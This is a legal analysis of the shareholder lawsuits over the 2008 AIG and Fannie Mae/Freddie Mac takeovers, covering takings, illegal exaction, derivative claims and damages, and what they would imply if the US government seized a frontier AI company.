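# Shareholder lawsuits over the AIG and Fannie Mae takeovers, and what they imply for the seizure of an AI company

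## What shareholders can claim when the government takes control of a company

No court has decided what shareholders could recover if the United States government seized an AI company on national security grounds. (An AI company here is a private developer of the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic or OpenAI.) Lawyers therefore look to the closest comparison, September 2008, when the government took control of the insurer American International Group (AIG) and of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy home mortgages from lenders. Private shareholders of all three companies sued.

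Mahoney observed in *Takings Claims in the Aftermath of the Financial Crisis* that a number of the suits had real staying power, although some people derided them as frivolous. The results are mixed. In the AIG case, one of the best known, a trial judge ruled in 2015 that the government had acquired its stake unlawfully but owed the shareholders nothing. An appeals court vacated the finding of unlawfulness in 2017 because the claim belonged to the company, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2018, according to SCOTUSblog's *Starr International Company Inc. v. United States*. The shareholders of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac lost most of their suits but won $812 million in a contract case, and an appeals court affirmed that result in July 2026.

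*The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) counted 40 companies in which the US government had bought stakes, beginning with 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, and stressed that these were not rescues. In June 2026 President Trump told reporters that he was open to partial government ownership of AI companies, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted half of their stock, a plan that the law professor Somin (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, said would violate the Constitution. By October, *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) was calling for full government ownership. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argued that the security of AI labs is a national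 security responsibility and not a private business decision. It did not call for seizure, but anyone who did would start from the same premise. Anthropic was aiming in November for a valuation of $1.4 trillion in its public share offering, and *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) suggested that the company's long list of warnings to investors might omit the risk of a government seizure.

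### Four ways to take control

Porcaro uses a company small enough for mental arithmetic. It has 100 million shares, all of one class, at $2 each, so the whole company is worth $200 million. (Real companies can be messier: Anthropic, for one, separates the votes from the money.)

The simplest way for the government to take control is to take existing shares from their owners. If it takes all of them, it owes about $200 million, though the parties may dispute whether the buyer of an entire company should pay a premium. It could instead take 51 percent for $102 million and, as majority owner, hire and fire the directors. The other owners would keep their 49 million shares. They might also sue, and Porcaro thinks they would have an easier case if the government shut the company down than if it kept running the business much as before.

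Alternatively, the government can leave existing shares alone and have the company issue new ones to it. Suppose a company has 100 million shares worth $2 each and issues another 400 million to the government. The old owners keep all their shares, but their stake falls from 100 percent of the company to 20 percent. This reduction in existing owners' stake when a company issues new shares to someone else is called dilution. How much money they lose depends on what the government paid. If it paid $2 a share, the company has $800 million more in cash and each share is still worth $2, so the old owners lose voting power but no money. If it paid nothing, the company's $200 million value is spread over 500 million shares at 40 cents each, and the old owners' shares are worth $40 million in total. AIG agreed to issue the government a 79.9 percent stake as a term of an $85 billion loan, as the Federal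 Circuit's *Starr International Company v. United States* (2017) describes.

A statute may also let a public agency run the company. In a conservatorship, the agency receives the powers of the directors and shareholders. The 100 million shares still exist and people may go on trading them, but shareholders can't vote out a director. The share price depends on what the agency does next and on when, if ever, it returns control to the shareholders.

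The fourth method is to take the company's income. If the company earns $20 million a year and must pay all of it to the Treasury, a shareholder with a one percent stake keeps the stake but receives none of the income. The shares keep some value because buyers may bet that the arrangement will end. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac went into conservatorship in 2008, and the net worth sweep of 2012 required them to pay the Treasury all net worth above a small reserve each quarter.

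When the government takes a strip of someone's backyard for a road, the main legal question is the price. In 2008, the government took control of companies by means other than this kind of expropriation, as Davidson pointed out in *Takeovers and Takings in the Next Economic Crisis*. Shareholders complained that those means harmed their property, so much of the litigation was about whether they had a claim at all.

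### Taking, illegal exaction and breach of contract

A taking is the government's acquisition of private property for public use. The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause does not forbid the government to take a company, but it requires the government to pay "just compensation." No state had asked for the clause when ratifying the Constitution, and James Madison added it for reasons he did not explain, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Takings Clause*.

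An owner who claims a taking has to show that the government took something, that the thing was property, and that the government took it for public use (Morris 2014, *When a Bailout Is a Taking*). Shares fairly clearly count as property, because their owner can sell them and exclude other people from them. It is less clear whether voting rights or the prospect of dividends count as property on their own, because economic value alone does not make something property.

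The first element causes most of the difficulty. Courts may find a regulatory taking even where the government has interfered with property without seizing it. They weigh the economic impact on the owner, the extent to which the government upset the owner's investment-backed expectations, and the character of the government's action. Morris expected claims over government-controlled companies to be of this kind. Davidson, writing while the 2008 suits were pending, concluded that if the shareholders lost, later investors in companies whose failure could damage the whole economy would have fair warning that the government might do the same again, and a court could count that warning against them when weighing their expectations. Davidson called this a limited proposition. It concerns the rescue of failing companies in an economic crisis, and it does not obviously extend to investors in a solvent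 AI company.

An illegal exaction is money or property that the government obtained without legal authority, such as a tax that no law imposed. Whoever paid it may sue to recover it. An owner who alleges a taking accepts that the government could lawfully take the property and asks for compensation, while an owner who alleges an illegal exaction denies that the government had that power. A careful plaintiff makes both claims. Starr International, one of AIG's largest shareholders, argued that the Federal Reserve Act gave the government no authority to take shares in return for an emergency loan and, in the alternative, that the government had taken the shares without compensation. If a president seized an AI company by order, its shareholders would have the same two claims to consider. They might argue, as Porcaro notes, that the president needed approval from Congress.

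A claim for breach of contract depends on who made the promise. If the United States made it, the shareholder can sue the United States. More often the promise is in the terms of the shares, and it binds the company, even when a public agency is running it. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac shareholders brought all three kinds of claim against the United States in one group of cases, summarized in the Fed Circuit Blog's *Fairholme Funds, Inc. v. United States*, and the courts dismissed the claims the shareholders made in their own right. The contract case that succeeded was based on the terms of the shares.

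### Which court can award what

Nobody can sue the United States without its consent. The Tucker Act gives that consent for money claims. Those above $10,000 must go to the Court of Federal Claims, the trial court for most money claims against the government, and appeals go to the Federal Circuit. Under the U.S. Code's *Claims against United States generally; actions involving Tennessee Valley Authority*, the court hears claims founded on the Constitution, a federal statute or regulation, or a contract with the United States. These include claims for a taking, an illegal exaction or a breach of a government contract.

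The court can generally award only money. It has some power over disputes about government purchasing, and it can attach minor orders to a money judgment, such as an order to restore someone to a post or correct a record. It has no general power to order the government to give up control of a company.

A shareholder who wants the company back has to sue in a federal district court. These courts can set aside an agency's unlawful act, but they cannot award damages against the United States for it. A shareholder who also wants payment for the time the government controlled the company may therefore need a second suit. The district courts also hear contract claims against the company itself, and the $812 million case was one of these.

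In a private takeover, minority shareholders could also sue the controlling shareholder for breach of fiduciary duty. Under the law of Delaware, where AIG and many other large American companies are incorporated, a controlling shareholder owes duties of care and loyalty to the company and its other shareholders. Morris explains that these duties are of little use when the government is the controlling shareholder, because the statutes in which the United States consents to be sued do not cover state fiduciary law, and federal courts will not apply state law where it would frustrate a federal program. Starr also sued the Federal Reserve Bank of New York for breach of fiduciary duty, and lost in the district court and on appeal. Morris concludes that takings claims can fill this gap only under narrow conditions.

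### Whose claim it is

A shareholder can have a good claim, in the right court, and still lose because the claim belongs to the company. Such a claim is called derivative, and a shareholder may pursue it on the company's behalf only under strict conditions. A direct claim belongs to the shareholder, who can sue on their own behalf and keep any money recovered. Delaware courts distinguish the two by asking who suffered the harm and who would receive the money. A claim can be direct even if every shareholder suffered equally.

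In the small company, if the government takes an owner's shares, the owner has lost them personally and has a direct claim. If the company instead issues 400 million shares for nothing, the claim usually belongs to the company, because it gave away its stock too cheaply and so suffered the harm. Yet the owners can end up with the same amount either way. If the government takes 80 million of the 100 million existing shares without paying, the owners have 20 million left at $2 each, or $40 million. If the new shares dilute them to a fifth of the company, they have 100 million at 40 cents each, also $40 million. The Federal Circuit still treated the two as materially different in the AIG case. That distinction may be unpersuasive as economics, but it is the law in the court that hears the appeals, and it gives a government that wants control a reason to prefer new shares to existing ones.

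The conditions on derivative claims further weaken shareholders' position. Under Delaware law, a shareholder must first ask the directors to sue, and can sue without them only if they wrongfully refuse or could not have judged the request impartially. After a takeover, the directors may owe their seats to the government the shareholder wants them to sue. AIG's board refused, and the trial court dismissed the derivative claims.

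### Measuring the loss

Just compensation is payment for what the owner lost, usually measured by the property's market value at the time of the taking. In a case about flights over private land, reprinted in Oregon State University's *The Takings Clause*, the Supreme Court said the measure is "the owner's loss, not the taker's gain." Market value is what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. According to Justia's *Just Compensation*, courts exclude merely imaginary uses of the property and the owner's speculative schemes. Government lawyers would surely quote that rule against an AI company whose price depends on products that do not exist yet, but the company could easily reply that if real buyers pay for the prospect of those products, that prospect is part of the market price.

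A loss is the difference between what property is worth now and its but-for value, which is what it would have been worth if the government had not taken the disputed action. In the earlier example of the small company, suppose the company was healthy and trading at $2 when the government took its 400 million new shares for nothing. The but-for value of the old shares is $200 million and they are now worth $40 million, so the loss is $160 million.

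Now suppose the company is days from a bankruptcy that would leave its shareholders with nothing. The government lends it money and takes the same 400 million shares, and the stock recovers to 50 cents. The government's shares are worth $200 million, and the old owners' shares are worth $50 million. Compared with getting no loan, the old owners have lost nothing. The AIG trial judge reasoned in roughly this way, treating the loan and the demand for shares as a package. But compared with getting the same loan on lawful terms, without the government taking shares, the old owners have lost a great deal.

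The owner's loss may not be the right test for an illegal exaction. Starr argued that the government should pay the market value of what it had exacted, regardless of what the shareholders would have had without the exaction, according to the law firm Mintz (2017). The Federal Circuit resolved the case without ruling on this question.

The newest ruling on just compensation is the Supreme Court's *Pung v. Isabella County*, decided on June 23, 2026. A Michigan county foreclosed on a family's home over $2,241.93 in unpaid property tax and sold it at auction for $76,008, although its assessed value was $194,400. The Court held that the family was entitled to the auction price less the debt, or $73,766.07, at least where the government conducts the sale fairly. Somin (2026), in *Supreme Court Issues Terrible Takings Decision in Pung v. Isabella County*, objected that this abandons both market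 value and the rule that compensation should match the owner's loss. He has a point about tax sales. But the Court relied on the long history of such sales and on the owner's chance to avoid one by paying the debt, and neither would help a government that had seized an AI company. The Court also repeated that market value is the default when the government takes property for public use, with exceptions that include cases where market value is too hard to find or would be manifestly unjust "to owner or public." A government that faced paying a trillion dollars or more for an AI company would have a strong incentive to argue that an exception applied.

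## AIG at trial: an unlawful acquisition and no damages

Starr's lawsuit over AIG went to trial in the Court of Federal Claims in the autumn of 2014. AIG's former chief executive, Maurice Greenberg, controls Starr, and about 275,000 other shareholders had joined the case. Judge Thomas Wheeler heard 36 witnesses over 37 days, including the three officials who had led the rescue. In June 2015 he ruled that the acquisition was unlawful but awarded no damages. His ruling no longer binds any court, because the Federal Circuit vacated it without saying whether it was right. But Wheeler had to decide what the shares would have been worth without the rescue and takeover, a question that will come up whenever the government rescues a company and takes control of it in the same transaction.

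### The rescue of September 2008

AIG's insurance businesses were profitable in 2008. Its trouble came from two sidelines, which Wheeler's opinion describes in detail. One division had sold credit default swaps, contracts in which AIG collected premiums and promised to pay if a debt went bad. Many of the debts depended on home mortgages. AIG had to hand over cash as security when those debts lost market value or when its own credit rating fell, even if nobody had defaulted. AIG also lent out securities for cash and put most of that cash into risky mortgage investments with an average life of about five years, but the borrowers could return the securities and ask for their cash back within days.

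When the mortgage market collapsed, AIG faced many demands for cash at once. Its share price fell from $22.76 to $12.14 in the week ending Friday, September 12. That morning its chief executive, Robert Willumstad, told Timothy Geithner, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, that AIG needed $13 billion to $18 billion. By Sunday the estimate was $45 billion, and by Monday it was at least $75 billion. The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy early on Monday, which made private financing even harder to find. Geithner asked JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs to organize a private loan, but the bankers thought AIG needed tens of billions of dollars more than it was worth, and the effort failed.

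Geithner, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson and Federal Reserve Chairman Ben Bernanke believed that an AIG bankruptcy would be catastrophic for the financial system. On Tuesday, September 16, the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors approved a loan of up to $85 billion from the New York bank. AIG would pay about 12 percent interest, plus fees, and give up 79.9 percent of its stock. The Board kept the stake just under 80 percent because at 80 percent the lender would probably have had to put all of AIG's assets and debts on its books under accounting rules.

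Geithner called Willumstad that afternoon, gave AIG's directors about two hours to accept, and told him he would lose his job. The directors met around five o'clock, and eleven of the twelve voted for the loan because they thought it was better than bankruptcy. Edward Liddy, a retired head of the insurer Allstate, took over as chief executive two days later. The Treasury had found him within three hours.

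The terms then got worse for the shareholders. The Board of Governors had approved warrants, which are options to buy new shares at a set price. These would have carried no votes until the government exercised them, which would have cost it about $30 billion. The final agreement of September 22 instead gave the government preferred stock that carried 79.9 percent of the votes as soon as AIG issued it and could later be converted into ordinary shares. The government paid $500,000 for this stock, in addition to its commitment to lend. The government's outside lawyers had written in an email that avoiding a shareholder vote they did not control was a primary goal. The Board of Governors never voted on the change.

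Other firms borrowed from the Federal Reserve that month on much easier terms. By September 29, AIG had borrowed $55 billion at 12 percent, while the investment bank Morgan Stanley had borrowed $97.3 billion at 3 percent or less without giving up any stock.

AIG soon needed more help, and the rescue eventually reached $182.3 billion (Stempel, 2017, *Greenberg's Starr to Appeal AIG Bailout Case to Supreme Court*). In January 2011 AIG finished repaying the original loan, on which the government earned $6.7 billion in interest and fees. The government converted its preferred stock into ordinary shares and had sold all its AIG shares by the end of 2012.

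### Why the Federal Reserve could not take stock

The Federal Reserve made the loan under section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which Congress added in 1932 so that the central bank could lend to businesses other than banks in an emergency. The case concerned the wording in force before Congress amended the section in 2010, which set four conditions. The circumstances had to be "unusual and exigent," five governors had to approve, the borrower had to give satisfactory security, and the borrower had to be unable to get adequate credit elsewhere. The Act specified interest as the charge for such a loan, at a rate fixed "with a view of accommodating commerce and business."

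Wheeler found nothing in the Act about taking ownership of a borrower, and he concluded that the Federal Reserve could charge only interest for a loan. The government pointed to two other passages. One made emergency loans subject to whatever "limitations, restrictions, and regulations" the Board prescribed. The other gave the regional reserve banks the incidental powers necessary to carry on the business of banking. Following Supreme Court decisions from the 1920s, Wheeler answered that an incidental power only helps an institution do what Congress has authorized, and that running an insurance company was a separate activity. He also cited a 1945 statute that bars government bodies from turning a corporation into a government agency by acquiring control of it, unless Congress expressly allows it.

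A lender may hold a borrower's property, including shares, as security. In 1933, for example, the Federal Reserve lent L.N. Renault and Sons $25,000 to pay farmers for grapes, and took as security 5,000 shares in a brewing company and certificates for 99 barrels of brandy and rum. A borrower who repays gets the security back, but after AIG repaid its loan, the government kept the stock and sold it.

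The New York bank had put the AIG stock into a trust with three trustees, which was meant to solve the problem of who could legally own it. Wheeler was not persuaded, because the bank chose the trustees, all of whom had close ties to the Federal Reserve, and the trust existed solely for the Treasury's benefit. He also quoted an email that one of the bank's outside lawyers wrote the day after the rescue, saying that the government was "on thin ice and they know it."

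The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (2015) contested nearly all of this in a brief on appeal. It said that its officials believed they could legally take stock as part of the price of a loan, and that they created the trust because they had policy concerns about a central bank holding and voting AIG's shares. It also argued that Wheeler's reading would outlaw ordinary lending fees, and that taxpayers should not have to accept less than a commercial lender would. It added that AIG was an unusual borrower because the Federal Reserve did not supervise it and no single company had ever needed a larger rescue loan. Wheeler had stressed that no other emergency borrower gave up equity. The New York Fed replied that it had obtained something similar to equity when it financed JPMorgan Chase's purchase of the failing investment bank Bear Stearns.

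The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the case, *Starr International Co. v. United States*, made the related criticism that the clause granting incidental powers adds nothing if those powers cover only what Congress has already spelled out. Other courts had read the same words in the National Bank Act to include whatever is "convenient or useful" to an express power. The Federal Circuit noted that in October 2008 Congress required the Federal Reserve to report any warrants or other potential equity it received for emergency loans. That suggests some members of Congress thought such deals were possible, but requiring the Federal Reserve to report equity does not by itself authorize taking it, and Congress was reacting to what the Federal Reserve had just done.

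The point about fees makes "interest only" hard to defend, but Wheeler did not need to go that far. He could have ruled that the stock was different from a fee for the loan because it gave the lender four-fifths of the votes, enough to run the borrower, and outlasted the loan. On that narrower ground, a statute that authorizes a government agency to lend to an AI company but does not mention ownership would not let the agency demand control of the company in exchange for the loan.

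Wheeler also had to find a legal basis for the shareholders to sue for money. An illegal exaction violates the constitutional guarantee of due process, which does not itself promise payment, so he looked for a right to payment in the Federal Reserve Act. He concluded that the Act implied one, reasoning that the government could otherwise nationalize a private company without facing any claim.

### Why the board's vote did not cure it

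AIG's directors were independent of the government and had advice from three law firms when they voted for the deal. The government argued that AIG's agreement settled the matter. Wheeler thought AIG had been at the government's mercy, but he acknowledged that courts disagree about whether a board facing bankruptcy has a real choice. A federal judge in New York had dismissed Starr's separate suit against the New York Fed, observing that a choice between two bad options is still a choice.

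Wheeler held that consent is no defense to an illegal exaction, so he did not have to settle that disagreement. Officials have only the powers the law gives them, and a private party cannot add to those powers by giving in to an unlawful demand. He relied on a 1960 case about a shipping company called Suwannee, which needed federal permission to sell two ships to a foreign buyer. The official in charge agreed to the sale on condition that Suwannee pay the government $20,000. Suwannee paid, sold the ships and sued. The government argued that it could attach any condition because it could have refused permission altogether. The court disagreed, because nothing in the law allowed the official to raise money this way.

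The government's best precedent was a 1901 Supreme Court case in which a man had paid $2.50 an acre for public land when the legal price was $1.25, and could not get the difference back. Wheeler limited that case to an honest mistake, shared by both sides, about how much the government could charge, and the government had not taken 79.9 percent of AIG by mistake.

This part of the ruling would matter a great deal if the government pressed an AI company to hand over shares in return for a license or a contract. The directors might well agree, but on Wheeler's reasoning their agreement would not make the demand lawful.

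Wheeler did not decide whether there had also been a taking, because he had found an illegal exaction and only an authorized act can be a taking. One commentator, whose firm had advised AIG, called the distinction semantics in a post published by the American Bankruptcy Institute, reasoning that under either label the government has taken private property in violation of the Fifth Amendment. The distinction still hurt Starr in practice, because winning on illegal exaction left it without a ruling on its takings claim, and Wheeler then measured its loss by the rules for takings anyway.

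### With the loan or without it

Starr calculated its loss from the market price. AIG's shares closed at $3.31 on September 24, 2008, the first trading day when all the main terms of the deal were public. With the government's stake counted as ordinary shares, AIG had 14.69 billion shares and was worth $48.6 billion. The existing shareholders owned about a fifth of the company. If they had owned all of it, each of their shares would have been worth about $16.47, or $13.16 more. Starr's expert put the total loss, after an adjustment for some other securities, at $35.4 billion.

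That calculation assumes the Federal Reserve would have made the same loan without taking stock. Wheeler instead assumed there would have been no loan.

| | Same loan, no stock for the government | No loan |
|---|---|---|
| But-for value of an old share | $16.47 | $0 |
| Actual price on September 24, 2008 | $3.31 | $3.31 |
| Loss per share | $13.16 | None |

He asked what the shares would have been worth "if the Government had done nothing." His main authority was a Federal Circuit decision from the year before about car dealers who lost their franchises in the General Motors and Chrysler bailouts. He also cited a Supreme Court case in which people complained that a government program took the interest on their money. They had lost nothing, because without the program the money would have earned them no interest. Finally, he relied on the principle that the government should not have to pay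 for value it created itself. That principle applied because the $3.31 share price reflected an $85 billion public loan to the company.

Wheeler found that without the loan, AIG would have filed for bankruptcy, most likely that same week. Shareholders in a bankruptcy are paid only after every creditor, and the government produced evidence that in large American bankruptcies they typically receive nothing. AIG's position was worse than most, because insurance regulators would have seized its subsidiaries to protect policyholders. The private bankers' view that AIG needed far more money than it was worth also suggests that shareholders would have received nothing. One of AIG's own advisers had told the board that 20 percent of something was better than 100 percent of nothing, and Wheeler agreed.

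The award of zero damages is hard to dispute if AIG would otherwise have had no loan, but it is much less clear that this was the right comparison. A but-for comparison normally removes the unlawful act and leaves everything else in place. An unsigned blog post, *Judge Wheeler's Opinion in Starr* (2015), makes the obvious objection that the unlawful act was the demand for stock, not the loan. Wheeler himself had held that the Federal Reserve could lawfully make the loan, even at 12 percent.

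The Federal Reserve might have refused to lend without the stock, however, and in that case Wheeler's answer is right. He did not decide whether it would have refused, but his other findings suggest that it would have lent. Suppose a lawyer had told Geithner on September 16 that the law forbade taking any stock. Geithner could have lent to AIG for interest alone, or he could have let it fail, which he, Paulson and Bernanke all thought would be a catastrophe. The Federal Reserve was lending to other troubled firms for interest alone that month. It seems very unlikely that it would have let AIG fail.

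On the other side, one of the government's experts testified that without the stock, the loan would not have paid enough for the risk of lending to AIG. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York said that officials were also worried about moral hazard, meaning that other investors would take bigger risks if they saw AIG's shareholders escape the consequences of failure. These are reasons to charge a high price, but they are weaker reasons to think that officials would have refused to lend if they could charge only interest. The Federal Reserve might have raised the rate above 12 percent, which would have reduced the value of the shares.

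So a realistic version of Starr's comparison probably gives a loss well above zero and well below $35.4 billion. Starr's calculation uses $16.47 per share, but the shares had closed the previous week at $12.14, before most investors knew how much cash AIG needed. A court that awarded the full amount would have treated the shareholders as if the public had rescued their company and charged them only interest.

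Defenders of the zero award can argue more simply that nobody was entitled to a loan. The government's lawyer told Wheeler that if the Federal Reserve had wanted to harm AIG, all it had to do was nothing. But Wheeler had rejected much the same argument when he ruled the acquisition unlawful. Suwannee won its case even though, by that comparison, it lost nothing by paying. If the government had done nothing, Suwannee would not have had permission to sell its ships, and it presumably preferred selling them and paying $20,000 to keeping them.

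The two cases differ because Suwannee wanted permission to sell its own property, with no contribution from the government, while AIG wanted to borrow $85 billion. It is reasonable to be more generous to a government that has put in its own money, but AIG was already paying for that money through interest and fees, at a rate several times what other borrowers paid.

### The government's gain

The government made a profit of $22.7 billion on the rescue. Wheeler wrote that common sense suggested giving it back to AIG's shareholders. He did not order this, because compensation is based on the owner's loss. He also noted that Starr had not asked for the government's profits.

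The $22.7 billion was the government's profit on all the AIG stock it acquired, including stock that the Treasury paid for in later stages of the rescue. The government sold 1.66 billion shares for $51.6 billion. About 563 million of those shares came from the disputed 79.9 percent stake, which had cost the government $500,000. Their proportional part of the proceeds is $17.6 billion, which is a better estimate than $22.7 billion of what the government made from the act that Wheeler found unlawful.

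Law & Liberty's *From Kelo to Starr* argued that the judge had used the wrong remedy. On this view, a government that takes property unlawfully has to return it, or hand over the proceeds if it has sold it, regardless of the owner's loss. This objection is serious because if the government owes the same compensation whether or not it obeys the law, breaking the law costs it nothing extra. In a rescue, the owner's loss may be zero, so the government may have to pay nothing.

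The same article points out that shares in a company that cannot pay its bills may still be worth something, because the company might recover. This is why such shares often trade above zero. But the point does not help Starr much, because by September 16 AIG's only realistic chance of recovery was a government rescue.

The *Harvard Law Review* comment was more cautious. It found little precedent on what a court should award for an illegal exaction when the government can no longer return the property, and it called borrowing the rules for takings not unreasonable. But it questioned whether Wheeler had applied those rules correctly. A week after his decision, the Supreme Court decided *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*, about a program that required raisin handlers to set aside part of their crop for the government. The government argued that the program had raised the price of raisins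 and that courts should account for this benefit. The Court refused to speculate about what raisins would have been worth without the program, and said that compensation is normally measured by the property's market value when the government takes it.

Starr could say the same about AIG's shares, which had a daily market price. But the raisin program only supported prices in a market that would have existed anyway, while the loan kept AIG in existence. The Court also recognizes an exception that counts some benefits of the government's action. *Horne* therefore makes Wheeler's approach harder to justify, but it doesn't show that Starr should have received $35.4 billion.

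Wheeler himself wrote that the outcome was troubling, because the government could impose almost any terms on a company it saved from bankruptcy, knowing it would never have to pay damages. Philip Wallach drew a similar conclusion in Brookings' *Starr v. United States ruling favors legality over expediency*. He expected officials to shrug off harsh words and a $0 penalty, and he thought Congress and public opinion were more likely than the Court of Federal Claims to restrain the Federal Reserve. When the appeals court threw out the ruling in 2017, Dennis Kelleher, the head of the nonprofit Better Markets, welcomed the decision, telling Stempel that regulators might now deal with future shocks "without worrying about courts second-guessing them years later."

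All of this depends on AIG having been about to fail. Under Wheeler's method, shareholders of a healthy company would have a large loss. The American Bankruptcy Institute post made this point about Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which were already profitable when the Treasury began taking their profits in 2012. It applies at least as well to an AI company that investors are eager to fund. Shareholders face more risk if an AI company runs out of money to pay for its data centers, private lenders turn it down, and the government offers a loan in return for control.

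### The reverse stock split

Starr's second claim was about how the government later converted its preferred stock into ordinary shares. AIG's charter allowed it to issue five billion ordinary shares, and about three billion already existed, so too few were left to convert the government's whole stake. AIG had told a Delaware court in November 2008 that it could not raise the limit unless the ordinary shareholders approved in a separate vote. The government's preferred stock would not count in that vote.

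By early 2009 AIG's shares were sometimes closing below $1, and the New York Stock Exchange was threatening to remove them from trading. At the annual meeting on June 30, 2009, AIG proposed raising the limit to 9.225 billion shares, but the ordinary shareholders did not approve it. A second proposal, for a reverse stock split that would merge every 20 existing shares into one, passed with Starr's vote. A reverse split does not change what anyone owns, since one share worth $20 replaces 20 shares worth $1 each. But this one reduced the number of existing shares from three billion to 150 million without lowering the limit, which left 4.85 billion shares available for AIG to issue. The government could now convert its whole stake without the separate vote, and it did so in January 2011.

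Starr said that the government had planned this from the start, and its expert valued the claim at about $4.7 billion. Wheeler accepted that the split had let the government avoid the vote, but he found too little evidence that anyone had designed it for that purpose. AIG's chief financial officer testified that the split was his idea and was meant to keep the shares on the exchange. The first evidence of a plan to convert the stock dated from 2010, more than a year after the vote on the split. Wheeler rejected the claim, and the Federal Circuit affirmed that part of his judgment in 2017.

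## AIG on appeal: the claim belonged to the company

Both sides appealed Wheeler's judgment. Starr wanted damages, and the government wanted the finding of illegality reversed. On May 9, 2017, a three-judge panel of the Federal Circuit ended the case by deciding whose claim it was, a question Wheeler had answered before the trial. The panel held that if the government had paid too little for its 79.9 percent stake, it had wronged AIG, and only AIG could sue. AIG's directors had refused to sue in January 2013. The majority therefore did not consider whether the Federal Reserve could lawfully take stock, or what the shareholders had lost.

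### Why the loss was AIG's

People may generally sue over their own legal rights but not over someone else's. Starr's claims arose under federal law, so federal law determined whether they belonged to Starr or to AIG. But federal courts usually borrow state law on relations between a corporation and its shareholders, and AIG is a Delaware company. Under Delaware law, the answer depends on who suffered the harm and who would receive the money, a test set out in the 2004 case *Tooley v. Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette*.

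If the small company from the earlier example gives the government 400 million new shares for nothing, it gives up stock that should have brought in $800 million. Delaware courts call this an overpayment by the company. The old shares fall to 40 cents only because the company has $800 million less than it should. If the government later has to pay it that $800 million, the company is worth $1 billion, each of its 500 million shares is worth $2 again, and the old owners need no separate payment. The answer to both questions in the Delaware test is therefore the company.

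Starr argued that the AIG deal was in substance the same as seizing four-fifths of each owner's shares. The court replied that a transfer of existing stock creates a relationship between the old owner and the new one, while a new issue dilutes every share equally. This is a weak answer, because a government that seized four-fifths of every holding would also be treating every share equally. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, filed in the Supreme Court in February 2018, gives a better reason to treat the claim as the company's. Money that goes straight to shareholders bypasses the company, which then has less to pay its creditors.

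Paying the company fully compensates the old owners only if the court awards the right sum. Suppose it awarded the small company $160 million, which is what the old owners lost. The company would then be worth $360 million and the old owners' fifth would be worth $72 million, still $128 million less than they had before. The government's four-fifths stake would gain the other $128 million of its own payment.

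A recovery by the company also compensates the old owners only if they still hold shares. By the end of 2012 the government had sold 1.66 billion AIG shares, and only about 150 million had existed before it converted its stake. If AIG had sued and won, most of the benefit would have gone to people who bought their shares after the rescue, and a shareholder who sold all their shares in 2009 would have received nothing.

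Starr had other arguments for suing in its own name. It said the government owed AIG's shareholders a duty under the Fifth Amendment. The court found no authority for such a duty, and no reason why the government would owe it to the shareholders rather than to AIG when a deal with AIG affected them all. Starr also said that officials had set out to punish shareholders. Former Treasury Secretary Paulson had testified that the terms did punish them, though he did not mean it vindictively. The court thought the officials' motives had little bearing on who owned the claim, and Wheeler had not found that they targeted the shareholders directly.

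The argument about voting was more promising. By switching from warrants to voting preferred stock, the government had avoided a shareholder vote. But the court ruled that Starr had waived this argument, partly because Starr based its damages entirely on the share price and put no value on the lost vote. The court also doubted that losing the vote would have given Starr a direct claim, although the government's own brief to the Supreme Court gave the right to vote at an annual meeting as an example of a right that belongs to the shareholder. If the government denies shareholders of an AI company a vote, they would have a stronger case if they sued over the vote specifically and had an expert put a price on it.

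### The exception for controlling shareholders

Wheeler had let Starr sue directly under an exception the Delaware Supreme Court recognized in *Gentile v. Rossette* (2006). Suppose someone who owns 60 percent of a company makes it issue new shares to him at half their value. The company is underpaid for the stock, and value and votes also move from the small shareholders to him. The court said a claim over such a deal belonged to both the company and the small shareholders. The exception applied only if a shareholder with majority or effective control caused the company to issue too many shares for what it received, and if the controller's percentage rose at the other shareholders' expense.

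The government owned no AIG stock before the rescue, but Starr said the government was already in control because it was the only remaining lender and could dictate terms. According to Starr International's later request for Supreme Court review, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2017), New York Fed staff and advisers arrived at AIG on the evening of September 16, after the lending began, and the next day a New York Fed officer told AIG's executives that they were going to cooperate. The binding agreement that gave the government its stock followed on September 22.

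The Federal Circuit was willing to assume that the government had enormous leverage over AIG, but held that this did not amount to control. Under Delaware law, a party has control if it owes duties to the company, as a majority shareholder or an inside director does, or if it actually directs the company's business. An outside lender does not take on duties to the borrower's shareholders by making a harsh offer.

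That is convincing for the evening of September 16, when independent directors voted on the loan, but less so for the next six days, when AIG had a chief executive whom the government had chosen and the final terms got worse. The court did not discuss those six days in its analysis of control. It said only that Starr had not sufficiently shown that the government directed AIG's conduct. In the government's favor, AIG's directors voted again on September 21 and unanimously accepted the credit agreement.

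The exception rested on a controlling shareholder's duty of loyalty, so it might have failed even if the government had been in control. The court that dismissed Starr's separate suit in New York had held that Delaware's fiduciary duties did not bind the New York Fed in the rescue, according to Steptoe's *Starr Lawsuit Against NY Fed Over AIG Bailout Dismissed*.

Delaware has since abolished the exception, in *Brookfield Asset Management, Inc. v. Rosson* (2021). TerraForm Power's controlling shareholder had bought new shares from the company at a price below fair value, raising its stake from 51 percent to more than 65 percent, according to JD Supra's *Brookfield Asset Mgmt., Inc. v. Rosson*. The trial judge found the facts strikingly similar to those of *Gentile* and let the other shareholders sue directly. The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously reversed and overruled *Gentile*, in part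 because the exception conflicted with the simple test in *Tooley*. Shareholders can now bring such dilution claims only on the company's behalf, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Holds That Equity Dilution and Expropriation Claims May Only*.

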